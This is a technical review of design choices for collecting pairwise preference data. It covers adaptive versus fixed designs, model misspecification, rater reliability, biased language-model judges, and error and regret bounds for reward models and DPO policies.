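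GI1 is also faster than GI0 on large problems. On a laptop, with 101 items and all 5,050 pairs available, GI1 took 11 seconds and GI0 took 13 minutes. With 501 items and 125,250 pairs, GI1 took 2 hours and GI0 took about 20 days.

### When a fixed design does better

An adaptive design has to beat the fixed design that the experimenter would otherwise have used, which can be hard if the fixed design is based on a good guess of θ. *On the efficiency of adaptive designs* (Dette, Bornkamp and Bretz, 2010) compares a fixed design based on a guess with a two-stage design. In the two-stage design, the experimenter bases the first stage on the same guess, then estimates θ once and bases the second stage on that estimate.

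One example is the Rasch model. In preference terms, a new response has an unknown score θ, and the experimenter can compare it with reference responses of known score. The best reference has score θ. The fixed design always uses a reference at the guessed score. The two-stage design switches to a reference at the estimated score, but this may be a worse choice if the first stage is small.

Dette and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of the final estimate that includes this effect, and it agrees closely with their simulations. With half the comparisons in each stage, the formula gives the following results.

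| Error in the guessed score | Comparisons needed before adapting pays | Variance of the fixed design relative to the two-stage design, at 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 600 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | 1.02 |
| 1 | about 30 | 1.11 |
| 2 | about 10 | 1.63 |

The fixed design stays ahead for hundreds of comparisons if the guess is nearly right, but only by about 1%. If the guess is wrong by 2, it needs about 63% more comparisons for the same precision. So an experimenter who is unsure of the guess risks little by adapting. Dette and colleagues also find that the adaptive design is usually better in this model, mostly by a small margin, and that the fixed design is better only in very small samples.

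In their Poisson regression example, the fixed design is far better when the guess has the wrong sign, because the wrong guess happens to place the observations where the information is about 55 times higher than at the supposed optimum. This is weak evidence about comparisons. Information in the Poisson model can grow without limit, but a Bradley–Terry comparison contributes information of at most a quarter of the squared length of z.

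With a larger first stage, more comparisons lose information because of the bad guess, while with a smaller one, the later comparisons are chosen less well. If the guess is wrong by 1, each first-stage comparison loses about 0.053 units of information. After n₁ such comparisons, each later comparison loses about 0.32/n₁ units because of the error in the estimate. The total loss over n comparisons is smallest when n₁ is about 2.4√n, or 24 when n is 100.

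In *Information in a Two-Stage Adaptive Optimal Design*, Lane, Yao and Flournoy prove that the best first-stage size is of order √n for a different model, with normal errors and an exponentially declining mean. They add that this result has little practical value because, in a finite sample, the quality of the starting guess can matter more than √n. When the starting point is close enough to the optimum, it is best to put all the observations in the first stage. They suggest calculating the best first-stage size for each plausible θ and averaging these sizes over a prior. In their example with 100 observations, this gives a first stage of 42.

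The greedy information rule updates the estimate after every answer, so no single bad estimate affects many comparisons. In the Rasch example, the estimate after k well-chosen comparisons has a variance of about 4/k, and its error reduces the information from the next comparison by a fraction of about 1/k. Over n comparisons, these losses add up to the information from about log n comparisons, or 5 of the first 100 and 7 of the first 1,000. A fixed design loses 6 of the first 100 and 60 of the first 1,000 if its guess is wrong by 0.5, and 1 and 10 if its guess is wrong by 0.2. The calculation leaves out the poor quality of the first few estimates, so the real losses from adapting are somewhat higher.

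The precision of a small adaptive experiment is also harder to predict. Lane and colleagues examine the usual information measure, which is calculated as if the chosen design points had been fixed. It fell at least 10% short of the design's expected information in about 39% of experiments with 20 of 100 observations in the first stage, and in about 19% with 80 of 400. In their simulations, even the correct expected information overstated the precision of the estimate. However, when they estimated the information after the experiment, the usual formula did almost as well as the more complicated alternatives.

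## What is estimated when raters do not fit the model

The theorems and simulations above assume that some θ\* reproduces the raters' choice probabilities, and they are about how precisely a design estimates it. Under misspecification no such θ\* exists. If the experimenter draws pairs from a fixed distribution, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges, but its limit depends on that distribution. Two experimenters who ask the same raters about different pairs can therefore get different scores, however many answers they collect.

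### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Suppose raters prefer the first option of a pair with probability q, and the model gives this a probability of p. For that pair, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the raters is

D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average log-likelihood per answer that the model loses by using p instead of q. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If each pair gets a share π of the comparisons, then with more data the average log-likelihood tends to

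Σ π [q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] = −Σ π h(q) − Σ π D(q‖p),

where the sums run over pairs and h(q) is the entropy of an answer. The entropy term does not contain θ, so maximising the likelihood means minimising the average divergence. The average gives each pair the weight it has in the data, and a pair that nobody asks about has no weight at all.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) traces the general result to a 1982 paper by White. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove it for pairwise comparisons and check it by simulation. They changed the choice probabilities of a Bradley–Terry model so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error relative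 to those closest scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for raters who fit the model.

### An example with three items

Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. Odds multiply along a chain in the Bradley–Terry model, so odds of 4 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 16 to 1 for A over C, or 94%. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity by the distance between a pair's true log-odds and the log-odds the model implies, which is 2.77 for A and C.

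Disagreement between raters can cause departures of this kind. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that averaged preferences can be intransitive even if each person's are transitive. For example, if a third of raters rank the items A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Disagreement cannot fully explain the 80/80/50 example, though. If 80% of raters rank A above B and 80% rank B above C, at least 60% do both and so rank A above C. An even split between A and C requires another cause, such as raters paying attention to different features in different pairs.

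To find the closest model, let A–C get a share π of the comparisons and let the other two pairs divide the rest equally. By symmetry the fitted score of B lies halfway between the other two. If s is the gap between neighbours, the A–C gap is 2s, and setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

(1 − π)(0.8 − σ(s)) = 2π(σ(2s) − 0.5).

| Share of comparisons on A–C | Fitted chance of A over B, and of B over C | Fitted chance of A over C |
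|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 72% | 87% |
| One third | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 56% | 62% |
| 90% | 51% | 52% |
| What raters do | 80% | 50% |

The model is wrong about all three pairs when each gets an equal share of the comparisons. If A and C are never compared, it fits the collected data perfectly but is off by 44 percentage points on A–C. A check of the fit would not reveal this error.

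### Which rules ask about A and C

Random pairing and a round robin both give the pairs equal shares, which leads to 70%. Entropy sampling leads to 94% because it picks the pair with the smallest fitted gap. As long as the estimated order is A, B, C, the A–C gap is the sum of the other two, so the rule does not pick A–C, the only pair on which raters are really split. A rule that picks the pair with the largest predicted difference keeps returning to A–C, which moves the fit towards the last rows of the table.

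The D-criterion can lead to either kind of answer. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, give an exact condition for a D-optimal design to compare only neighbours in a chain. For three items, the design omits A–C if

w_AC · (1/w_AB + 1/w_BC) ≤ 1,

where w is the weight p(1 − p) at the assumed scores. At the 80/80/94 fit the left side is 0.69, so the design omits A–C. At the 60/60/70 fit it is 1.76, so the design includes it.

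Each fit therefore leads the greedy information rule to continue the kind of design that produced it. Suppose an experimenter starts with many A–B and B–C comparisons and then follows the rule. It never picks A–C, so no answer ever contradicts the fitted 94%. If the experimenter instead starts with many comparisons of all three pairs in equal numbers, the share of A–C settles at about 29% and the fitted chance at 72%. Ignoring random error, a starting A–C share below about 9% leads to the first result, and a larger share leads to the second. In a real study that begins with a few noisy answers, random error could decide which limit the estimate approaches. This cannot happen when the model is correct, because both designs then lead to the same θ\*.

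The problem grows with the number of items. The D-optimal design compares only neighbours if the items are evenly spaced and each beats the next more than about 74% of the time, by the condition of Kahle and colleagues. For 20 items that is 19 of the 190 pairs, and the model alone determines the predictions for the other 171. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, drew random scores and found that the D-optimal design used fewer distinct pairs on average as the spread of the scores increased.

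Reward models face a similar problem when their training pairs differ from the pairs they later score. Pukdee and colleagues trained a separate linear reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82% for the model trained on UltraFeedback, 78% for one trained on a second dataset, and 74–75% for the two trained on datasets that concentrate on safety. The datasets also came from different raters, so the choice of pairs may explain only part of the difference.

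### When a wrong model still ranks well

In every row of the table, the fitted order is A, B, C. A developer who needs only a ranking might therefore tolerate the errors in the fitted probabilities. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) provides the best support for this view but also shows a clear limit to it.

One study tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and human votes between language models in Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. It then compared Elo ratings, which update Bradley–Terry scores a little after each game, with more flexible methods. In StarCraft, with about 39 games per player, Elo predicted better, with a log loss of 0.571 against 0.675 for a method that estimates each pair's win rate separately. In Hearthstone, with about 4,600 games for each of 27 decks, the separate estimates did slightly better, at 0.685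 against 0.690. The simpler model tends to predict better when data are sparse because the flexible ones have too many parameters to estimate. On Chatbot Arena the methods were almost equal, so the departure from Bradley–Terry detected in its 1.5 million votes had little effect on prediction.

For rankings, Tang and colleagues prove a result about designs that draw the two items of a pair independently, with item j drawn with probability πⱼ. At the limit of the MLE, every item i satisfies

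Σⱼ πⱼ P(i beats j) = Σⱼ πⱼ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

The left side is the item's average win rate and the right side increases with θᵢ, so the fitted scores rank the items by average win rate. This ranking is correct if preferences have strong stochastic transitivity, which means a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The 80/80/50 example lacks this property because C does better than B against A. Its ranking is still correct with equal pairing, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

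Selective pairing can reverse a ranking even under strong stochastic transitivity. In an example with five players, Tang and colleagues compare only the pairs 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the fitted scores are 0.89 for player 2 and 4.60 for player 3, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of the time. After 10,000 simulated games, the 90% bootstrap intervals for these scores were 0.72 to 1.17 and 4.18 to 4.68. The intervals measure only uncertainty about the limit of the estimate, so they can be narrow even when that limit ranks the players wrongly.

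The same thing happens in the three-item example if the experimenter compares B and C only with A. The fit then gives C the same score as A and gives B a much lower one. It predicts that C beats B 80% of the time, although raters actually prefer B to C 80% of the time. Forced coverage has this drawback when it always uses the same reference item. Adaptive rules also violate the condition of independent draws, since they choose each pair based on how its two items relate. So the argument that a wrong model still ranks well is much weaker for adaptive data than for random pairs.

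### Designs for a wrong response curve

A robust design gives up some precision under the assumed model to limit the bias if the model is wrong. Wiens, in *I-robust and D-robust designs on a finite design space*, develops such designs for regression. The true mean response is the fitted function plus an unknown departure. The departure must be uncorrelated with the regressors when all candidate design points have equal weight, and its size is at most τ/√n. Wiens takes the worst departure within this limit and minimises the resulting mean squared error. For predictions, the loss has the form

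(1 − ν) · variance + ν · largest squared bias, with ν = τ²/(σ² + τ²),

where σ² is the noise variance and both terms are suitably scaled. Setting ν = 0 gives the ordinary optimal design. As ν approaches 1, the best design spreads the observations evenly, because an even spread removes the departure's effect on the estimated parameters. Wiens computes intermediate designs with an algorithm similar to Wynn's and also gives versions that adapt to the responses.

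In the theory, the departure from the model shrinks as n grows. If its size is fixed instead, τ must grow like √n, ν tends to 1, and the case for an even spread becomes stronger with more data. The experimenter also has to choose τ without knowing how wrong the model is. The method uses least squares, so it can serve as a guide for comparisons but has no guarantee there.

If the true chances were 80%, 80% and 94%, exactly as the model says, comparing every pair equally often would take about 15% more comparisons than the D-optimal design to reach the same determinant. That is a fairly small increase for an experimenter who doubts the model and wants to avoid predicting 94% for an evenly matched pair.

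### Raters who differ in reliability

Some apparent inconsistency comes from how raters are matched with pairs. If careless raters who answer at random happened to get all the A–C comparisons, they would produce the 80/80/50 pattern even if everyone else followed the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow for this by giving rater j a reliability β for each category of topic, such as law or music:

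P(first option wins) = σ(β θᵀz).

A rater with β = 0 answers at random, and a larger β means more decisive answers. One comparison contributes information β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, so the D-score becomes

β² p̂(1 − p̂) · zᵀM⁻¹z.

Dual active learning evaluates this score for every combination of rater and conversation and picks the combination with the best score. The best rater depends on the pair. The table gives β²p(1 − p) for two score gaps θᵀz.

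| Reliability β | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 4.92 | 0.17 |

The most reliable rater is by far the most useful for the close pair but the least useful for the other pair, because that rater's answer there is almost certain in advance. A procedure that selected raters and conversations separately would not account for this.

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimator is asymptotically D-optimal and that it improves on selecting only raters, only conversations, or neither. Their main theory treats the reliabilities as known, but in practice the experimenter has to estimate them from earlier answers by the same raters, and adaptive pairing can inflate some measures of reliability. The model also assumes that all raters share one θ and differ only in how decisively they follow it, so it can discount careless raters but cannot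 represent careful raters who want different things. Liu and colleagues warn that fixed features may bias the reward estimates if they cannot express the true preferences.

### Language-model judges with systematic bias

Developers often use language models as a cheap substitute for human judges, but these models can have biases that a reliability parameter does not capture, such as favoring a particular style. One remedy is to calibrate the model on human answers, so that when it gives an option a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that option 70% of the time. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how selecting pairs can undo this calibration.

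Suppose people are evenly split on two kinds of pair, and in both kinds the first response is more formal by one unit. The judge prefers the first response 60% of the time in one kind and 40% in the other. If both kinds are equally common, the judge's errors cancel and the fitted weight on formality is correctly zero. If the selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from the first kind, the judge prefers the more formal response 56% of the time overall, and the fitted weight is 0.24. In general, the error in the fitted weight depends on the average of the judge's error multiplied by z, and the selection rule changes how much each kind of pair counts in that average.

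Their remedy is to estimate human preferences and the judge's bias together. They model the judge as

P(judge prefers the first option) = σ(θᵀz + aᵀv),

where v contains features that describe the bias and a is an unknown parameter. Human answers to a separate, trusted set of comparisons follow the same model without the aᵀv term. The joint information matrix has a block A for θ, a block D for a and a block C for their overlap. The effective information about human preferences is

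I_eff = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

The subtracted term is the information lost because a preference and a bias can explain the same answers. Suppose there is one preference feature and one bias feature, only judges answer, and either answer is equally likely in every pair. If both features equal 1 in every pair, all three blocks equal 0.25 per comparison and I_eff is zero, so no number of judge answers can separate preference from bias. If the bias feature is zero in half the pairs, C and D fall to 0.125 and I_eff rises to 0.125. An ordinary D-optimal rule for θ scores both cases at 0.25.

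Du and colleagues choose the comparisons that minimise the trace of I_eff⁻¹, after weighting each direction by its effect on the policy trained with the reward model. They tested the method on archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges, using 32 to 512 new human answers and 256 to 1,024 judge answers. They measured regret, which is the resulting policy's loss relative to a policy based on a reference model fitted to other human answers.

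| Selection rule | Mean regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same criterion, with A instead of I_eff | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| With I_eff | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Regret was 29% lower than with the matched criterion that ignores the overlap, and 19% lower than with D-optimality. But accuracy in predicting human choices was only 0.05 percentage points higher than with random selection, so most of the benefit appears when results are compared with a fitted reference, and very little appears in predictions of what people chose.

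The method also needs a good description of the bias. Du and colleagues learned the bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and judge answers, and they did not count these in the budgets. In a simulation with 960 judge answers, the adjusted design did worse than the unadjusted one when the earlier sample was small, about equally well when it was the same size, and better when it was twice as large. A developer with few paired human and judge answers may therefore be better off without the adjustment. The method also assumes that the human answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

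### Ranking without a parametric model

A more radical remedy is to define the scores directly from the choice probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for rankings of language models. One of its scores is the Borda score, an item's average chance of beating each of the others. In the 80/80/50 example, it is 0.65 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.35 for C. Another is the Bradley–Terry score, fitted to the log-odds of every pair by least squares with all pairs weighted equally. The fitted scores give A a 72% chance of beating C. Neither target depends on which pairs the experimenter asks about most.

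To estimate such scores, Frauen and colleagues first predict each choice probability with any machine-learning model, then use the collected answers to correct the prediction. In the simplest case, take a pair with true probability q and prediction q̂, which the experimenter labels with a known probability π. The corrected value is q̂ if the pair goes unlabelled and q̂ + (y − q̂)/π if a rater gives the answer y. Its average is

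q̂ + π · (q − q̂)/π = q,

so errors in the prediction cancel. Dividing by π gives more weight to answers about rarely chosen pairs, which is how the method removes the influence of the design. In their simulations with 1,000 contexts, nominal 95% confidence intervals for Borda scores had 94% coverage with the correction and 17% without it.

The labelling probabilities still affect the variance. If a pair labelled with probability π contributes variance V/π and costs c to label, the total variance for a given budget is smallest when π is proportional to √(V/c). For Borda scores, V is proportional to q(1 − q), so at equal cost the example's A–B, B–C and A–C pairs would get 31%, 31% and 38% of the comparisons. A–C gets the most because it is the most evenly split pair, whereas a D-optimal design at the 80/80/94 fit would omit it. For log-odds scores, V is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), because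 the log-odds of a lopsided pair are harder to estimate, and A–C's share falls to 29%.

The measured gains from these probabilities are small. In 50 simulated experiments, they reduced the mean squared error by about 8% for Borda scores and 4% for log-odds scores compared with random labelling, and the confidence intervals for the two policies overlapped in both cases. When the data did follow the Bradley–Terry model, a version based on that model gave more precise estimates than the version that protects against a wrong model.

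Frauen and colleagues require every pair to have a positive chance of selection in every context, and they warn that very small chances make the estimates unstable. The greedy information rule breaks this requirement because it gives every pair but one no chance of selection. They suggest mixing in some random selections, which restores it. Their theory also assumes that the labelling probabilities are fixed before the new answers arrive. It covers ranking a known list of items, so it does not by itself provide a reward model for responses that nobody has compared.

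## Guarantees for reward models and the policies trained on them

If a reward model's score is linear in known features and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, we can bound the error in any predicted score difference after a finite number of comparisons. This bound also limits how badly a policy (a rule for producing responses) can perform when trained on the estimated scores.

### A finite-sample bound on reward error

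The consistency proof for adaptive designs already contains most of the argument. Suppose no allowed θ gives any pair a score gap above B, so that the smallest possible weight is κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)). Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, add a ridge penalty of λ‖θ‖²/2, which changes V to λI + Σ zₖzₖᵀ. With S = Σ εₖzₖ as before, setting the gradient to zero gives

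Σₖ [σ(θ̂ᵀzₖ) − σ(θ\*ᵀzₖ)] zₖ + λ(θ̂ − θ\*) = S − λθ\*.

Each bracket equals zₖᵀ(θ̂ − θ\*) times a weight of at least κ. The left side is therefore G(θ̂ − θ\*) for a matrix G that is at least κV in every direction. Solving for the error and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for every z,

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ\*)| ≤ (1/κ) · √(zᵀV⁻¹z) · (√Q + √λ ‖θ\*‖), where Q = SᵀV⁻¹S.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Q is at most 2 log(1/δ) + log(det V / det λI), a bound that grows like d log n. This holds for adaptive designs too, because it requires only that each error has mean zero given the past. The argument also requires θ̂ to lie in the allowed set. Scheid and colleagues ensure this with a projection, which doubles the constant.

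The factor 1/κ equals 2 + exp(B) + exp(−B), so it grows exponentially with the largest gap.

| Largest score gap B | Chance that the better option wins | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 57 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 405 |

Since the error falls like 1/√n, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given error grows like 1/κ². This is pessimistic, because the large-sample variance zᵀM⁻¹z is at most zᵀV⁻¹z/κ, which means the number actually needed grows at most like 1/κ.

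*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses a sharper bound, from earlier work on logistic bandits. If the experimenter compares m distinct pairs in a fixed design, then for any one z of length at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ\*)| ≤ 2.4 · √(zᵀM⁻¹z) · √log(2(2 + m)/δ).

This bound contains neither κ nor the factor of about √d hidden in √Q. But it applies only when zᵀM⁻¹z is below 1/γ for every compared pair, where γ = 64(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)). The D-scores of the comparisons already made add up to d, and no weight exceeds ¼, so the largest zᵀM⁻¹z is at least 4d/n. The condition therefore requires n ≥ 4dγ. With 15 features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, that is about 132,000 comparisons, so bounds of this kind are more useful for showing how errors scale than for choosing how many comparisons to collect.

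### Designs fixed in advance

An experimenter who ignores the weights p(1 − p) can choose every pair in advance. If the design is G-optimal for V, then, apart from rounding, zᵀV⁻¹z is at most d/n for every candidate pair, so zᵀM⁻¹z is at most d/(κn). No design, even one based on the true weights, can bring the largest zᵀM⁻¹z below 4d/n. Ignoring the weights therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given worst-case variance by at most 1/(4κ), which is 2.4 if gaps stay below 2 but about 100 if they can reach 6.

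Two papers from 2024 accept this cost. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, consider questions with K answers each. A rater sees one question and ranks all its answers, following the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by choosing the best item first, then the best of the rest, and so on. Their method, Dope, finds the probabilities πᵢ that maximise

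log det Σᵢ πᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ,

where the columns of Aᵢ are the feature differences between the answers to question i. It then draws n questions with these probabilities and fits θ once. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to this setting. The same design minimises the largest total prediction variance of any question, and it never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 distinct questions.

For any question, the squared errors in the score differences add up to at most a constant times K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ))/n. The expected number of misordered pairs is at most

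Σ exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d),

where the sum runs over all pairs, Δ is a pair's true gap and C is an unspecified constant. This second bound is empty until n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². The powers of K are probably an artefact of the proof, since a ranking of five answers contains more information than a ranking of two, and Mukherjee and colleagues say that the dependence on K may not be tight.

In tests on 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each and 100 features, Dope needed 150 rankings to match the accuracy that the next-best method, APO, reached after 500. APO selects the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. On 2,000 questions with two answers each from Anthropic's dialogue data, Dope needed 300 comparisons and the other methods needed 1,000. The feedback was generated by a linear model fitted to the real rankings, so the model was correct by construction.

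Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether estimating the weights would help. They simulated 500 comparisons with 36 features. The plug-in designs started with Dope, estimated θ once, and used the D-optimal design at that estimate for the remaining comparisons.

| Design | Largest squared prediction error | Pairs misordered |
|---|---|---|
| Dope, ignoring the weights | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| Plug-in after 400 comparisons | 19.8 | 10.4% |
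| Plug-in after 300 | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Plug-in after 200 | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Plug-in after 100 | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| D-optimal with the true θ | 9.2 | 9.2% |

Knowing the weights reduced the prediction error by 42%, but estimating them from a few hundred answers made the predictions worse, though it hardly affected the ranking unless the switch came early. A likely reason is that a fit with 36 parameters and 100 answers exaggerates the score gaps, so the design neglects pairs that only appear decided. The test is weaker evidence against the greedy information rule, which is asymptotically optimal under the model and, unlike these plug-in designs, can correct a bad estimate after every answer.

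Scheid and colleagues also choose all the pairs in advance, but they judge the reward model by the responses selected with it. For each prompt, the developer selects the response with the highest estimated score. The regret is the true score of the best response minus that of the selected one, on the prompt where this difference is largest. Their method, ODPO, computes an unweighted optimal design over all pairs that share a prompt, asks about each pair in proportion to its share of the design, and fits θ once.

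The bound on reward error derived above also bounds the regret. Let a\* be the best response and â the selected one. Since â has the higher estimated score, its true shortfall θ\*ᵀ(a\* − â) is at most the error in the estimated difference between the two scores, which the bound covers with z = a\* − â. The design keeps zᵀV⁻¹z near d/T after T comparisons, and √Q is of order √(d log T), so the regret is of order d√(log T / T). Scheid and colleagues also prove that every method has a regret of at least d·e⁻⁵/(4√T) on some problem, so the rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

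The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, however. The features and θ\* have length at most 1, so the regret can't exceed 2. With 16 features and a million comparisons, the upper bound on the expected regret is about 1.95 and the lower bound is about 0.00003. The bounds are useful mainly for showing that twice as many features require about four times as many comparisons. The main text contains no experiments.

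Scheid and colleagues also show why the whole pool must be available at the start. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time. The responses to every prompt but the last differ only in one feature, and the responses to the last differ only in another. The experimenter can ask only one question about the second feature, so no selection rule can bring the worst-case regret to zero.

### Labels needed to order every pair correctly

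The 2024 designs aim for the same precision on every pair, whereas *Towards Optimality*, from February 2026, uses the gap-adjusted G-criterion described earlier. In its setting each prompt has two responses, and the experimenter wants the right sign of zᵀθ\* for every pair with probability at least 1 − δ. The difficulty of a problem is

ρ\* = min over designs of max over pairs of zᵀM̄⁻¹z / (zᵀθ\*)²,

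where M̄ is the average information per comparison. After ρ\* comparisons with the best design, the standard error of every gap is at most the gap itself. The algorithm approaches this design in stages.

1. Collect a starting set with an unweighted G-optimal design and estimate θ.
2. Compute the weighted design that best reaches a target precision on the pairs still undecided, collect those answers and estimate θ again.
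3. Drop the pairs whose estimated gap exceeds the target, halve the target and repeat step 2 until no pair is left.
4. Ask again about every pair from step 2, as many times as before, and fit the final model to the new answers only.

Step 4 doubles the data collected in the main stage so that the final data come from a fixed design, which the sharper confidence bound requires. Self-normalised bounds, such as the one on Q, allow adaptive data, although the paper states that they also require a fixed design. Using one here would avoid the repeated data collection but give a wider interval.

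The number of labels is at most ρ\* times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the starting set and for the condition on zᵀM⁻¹z. The paper proves that every method with the same guarantee needs an average of at least 8κρ\* log(1/(2.4δ)) labels, so the ρ\* term is within a factor of 1/(8κ) of the best possible, apart from logarithms. This factor is 1.2 for gaps up to 2 and 51 for gaps up to 6. However, the ρ\* term may not be the largest, because under the paper's definitions it exceeds the term for the condition on zᵀM⁻¹z only if some gap is below 1/√(3γ). With 15 features and 100 pairs, this threshold is about 0.012, which corresponds to raters splitting 50.3% to 49.7% on a pair.

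A simpler greedy rule in the same paper picks the pair with the largest value of

(confidence width) − |zᵀθ̂|.

The interval for the gap must shrink by this amount before it excludes zero. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with its own parameter, and the gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A rule that equalises the widths keeps collecting labels for all the pairs until the order of the last one is clear, while the new rule stops collecting labels for each pair once that pair's order is clear. Up to a common constant factor, the first rule needs about 51,000 labels and the second about 900.

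The paper's main test used fixed features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and real answers from Anthropic's dialogue data, in batches of 50. The greedy rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than random, D-optimal, 50:50 and other selection rules. The paper attributes the D-optimal rule's slow progress in later batches to its not using the answers, but the rule as printed contains estimated weights. The resulting reward models were then used to choose among eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the choices. The greedy rule did best at all three budgets, but its smallest lead was over D-optimality, and some confidence intervals included zero.

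The staged algorithm did best on simulated data with 15 features and up to 20,000 labels. The theorem does not cover the tested version, which fitted all the adaptive answers together and omitted step 4. The theorem's condition also could not have held with so few labels.

### From reward error to policy shortfall

Accurate scores for the compared pairs do not guarantee a good policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the maximum likelihood estimate converges in the directions the data cover, yet a policy that always chooses the response with the highest estimated score can still fail. It tends to choose responses whose scores are too high, and the largest overestimates tend to be where data are scarce. The paper proposes pessimism, which lowers a response's score when the estimate is uncertain.

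Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, design the comparisons for the policy directly. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the score of response y to prompt x, where π is the policy in training and π₀ the reference policy it starts from, and then maximises the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The goal is a policy with a high value of

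J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β now sets the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If π\* is the best policy, the shortfall J(π\*) − J(π) equals β · KL(π‖π\*). For a small parameter error Δ this is about (β/2) ΔᵀIΔ, where I is the Fisher information matrix of the policy. With linear scores, I is the covariance of the features of the responses that π\* produces. An error matters to the extent that it changes scores among those responses.

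Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall that are both proportional to

(1/n) · tr(I Σ⁺).

Here Σ is the average of ggᵀ over the design, g is the gradient of the implied score gap (βz for linear scores), and Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ in the directions that comparisons can determine. The lower bound is an average over possible values of θ\* and applies to every estimator. The criterion is in effect the A-criterion with each direction weighted by its influence on the policy. It leaves out p(1 − p), which the constants absorb, so the two bounds are close only if the score gaps are moderate.

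The matrix I still depends on the unknown π\*. Han and colleagues replace π\* with the reference policy, which the developer has before collecting any answers, so the design is fixed in advance, like the 2024 designs. They prove that the loss from this substitution goes to zero as the reference parameters approach the optimal ones.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the responses to each prompt differ in every direction that the comparisons as a whole can determine. Eight responses have at most seven linearly independent feature differences, so with linear scores the assumption fails when the comparisons can determine more than seven directions. The large-sample calculation requires only that the comparisons together cover every direction, so the criterion may well be sound where the theorem does not apply.

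In simulations with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, the average shortfall was 4–44% smaller than with Dope. Sampling responses from the reference policy did badly, because comparisons among its most probable responses left other directions uncertain. Han and colleagues then trained language models, comparing their method with an arbitrary selection of pairs. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, they selected 175 comparisons and obtained more reward for the same distance from the reference policy. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 dialogue pairs, and GPT-4.1, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's responses more often. Neither test included D-optimality, so they do not show that the policy criterion beats it on language models.

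### Which target should the design serve?

The papers differ on what a reward model is for. Mukherjee and colleagues bound both prediction errors and ranking errors. Scheid and colleagues prefer regret because two responses can be arbitrarily close in quality, which makes it pointless to require finding the better one. *Towards Optimality* objects that a model with zero regret may identify the best of three responses and still confuse the other two. Han and colleagues care only about the final policy.

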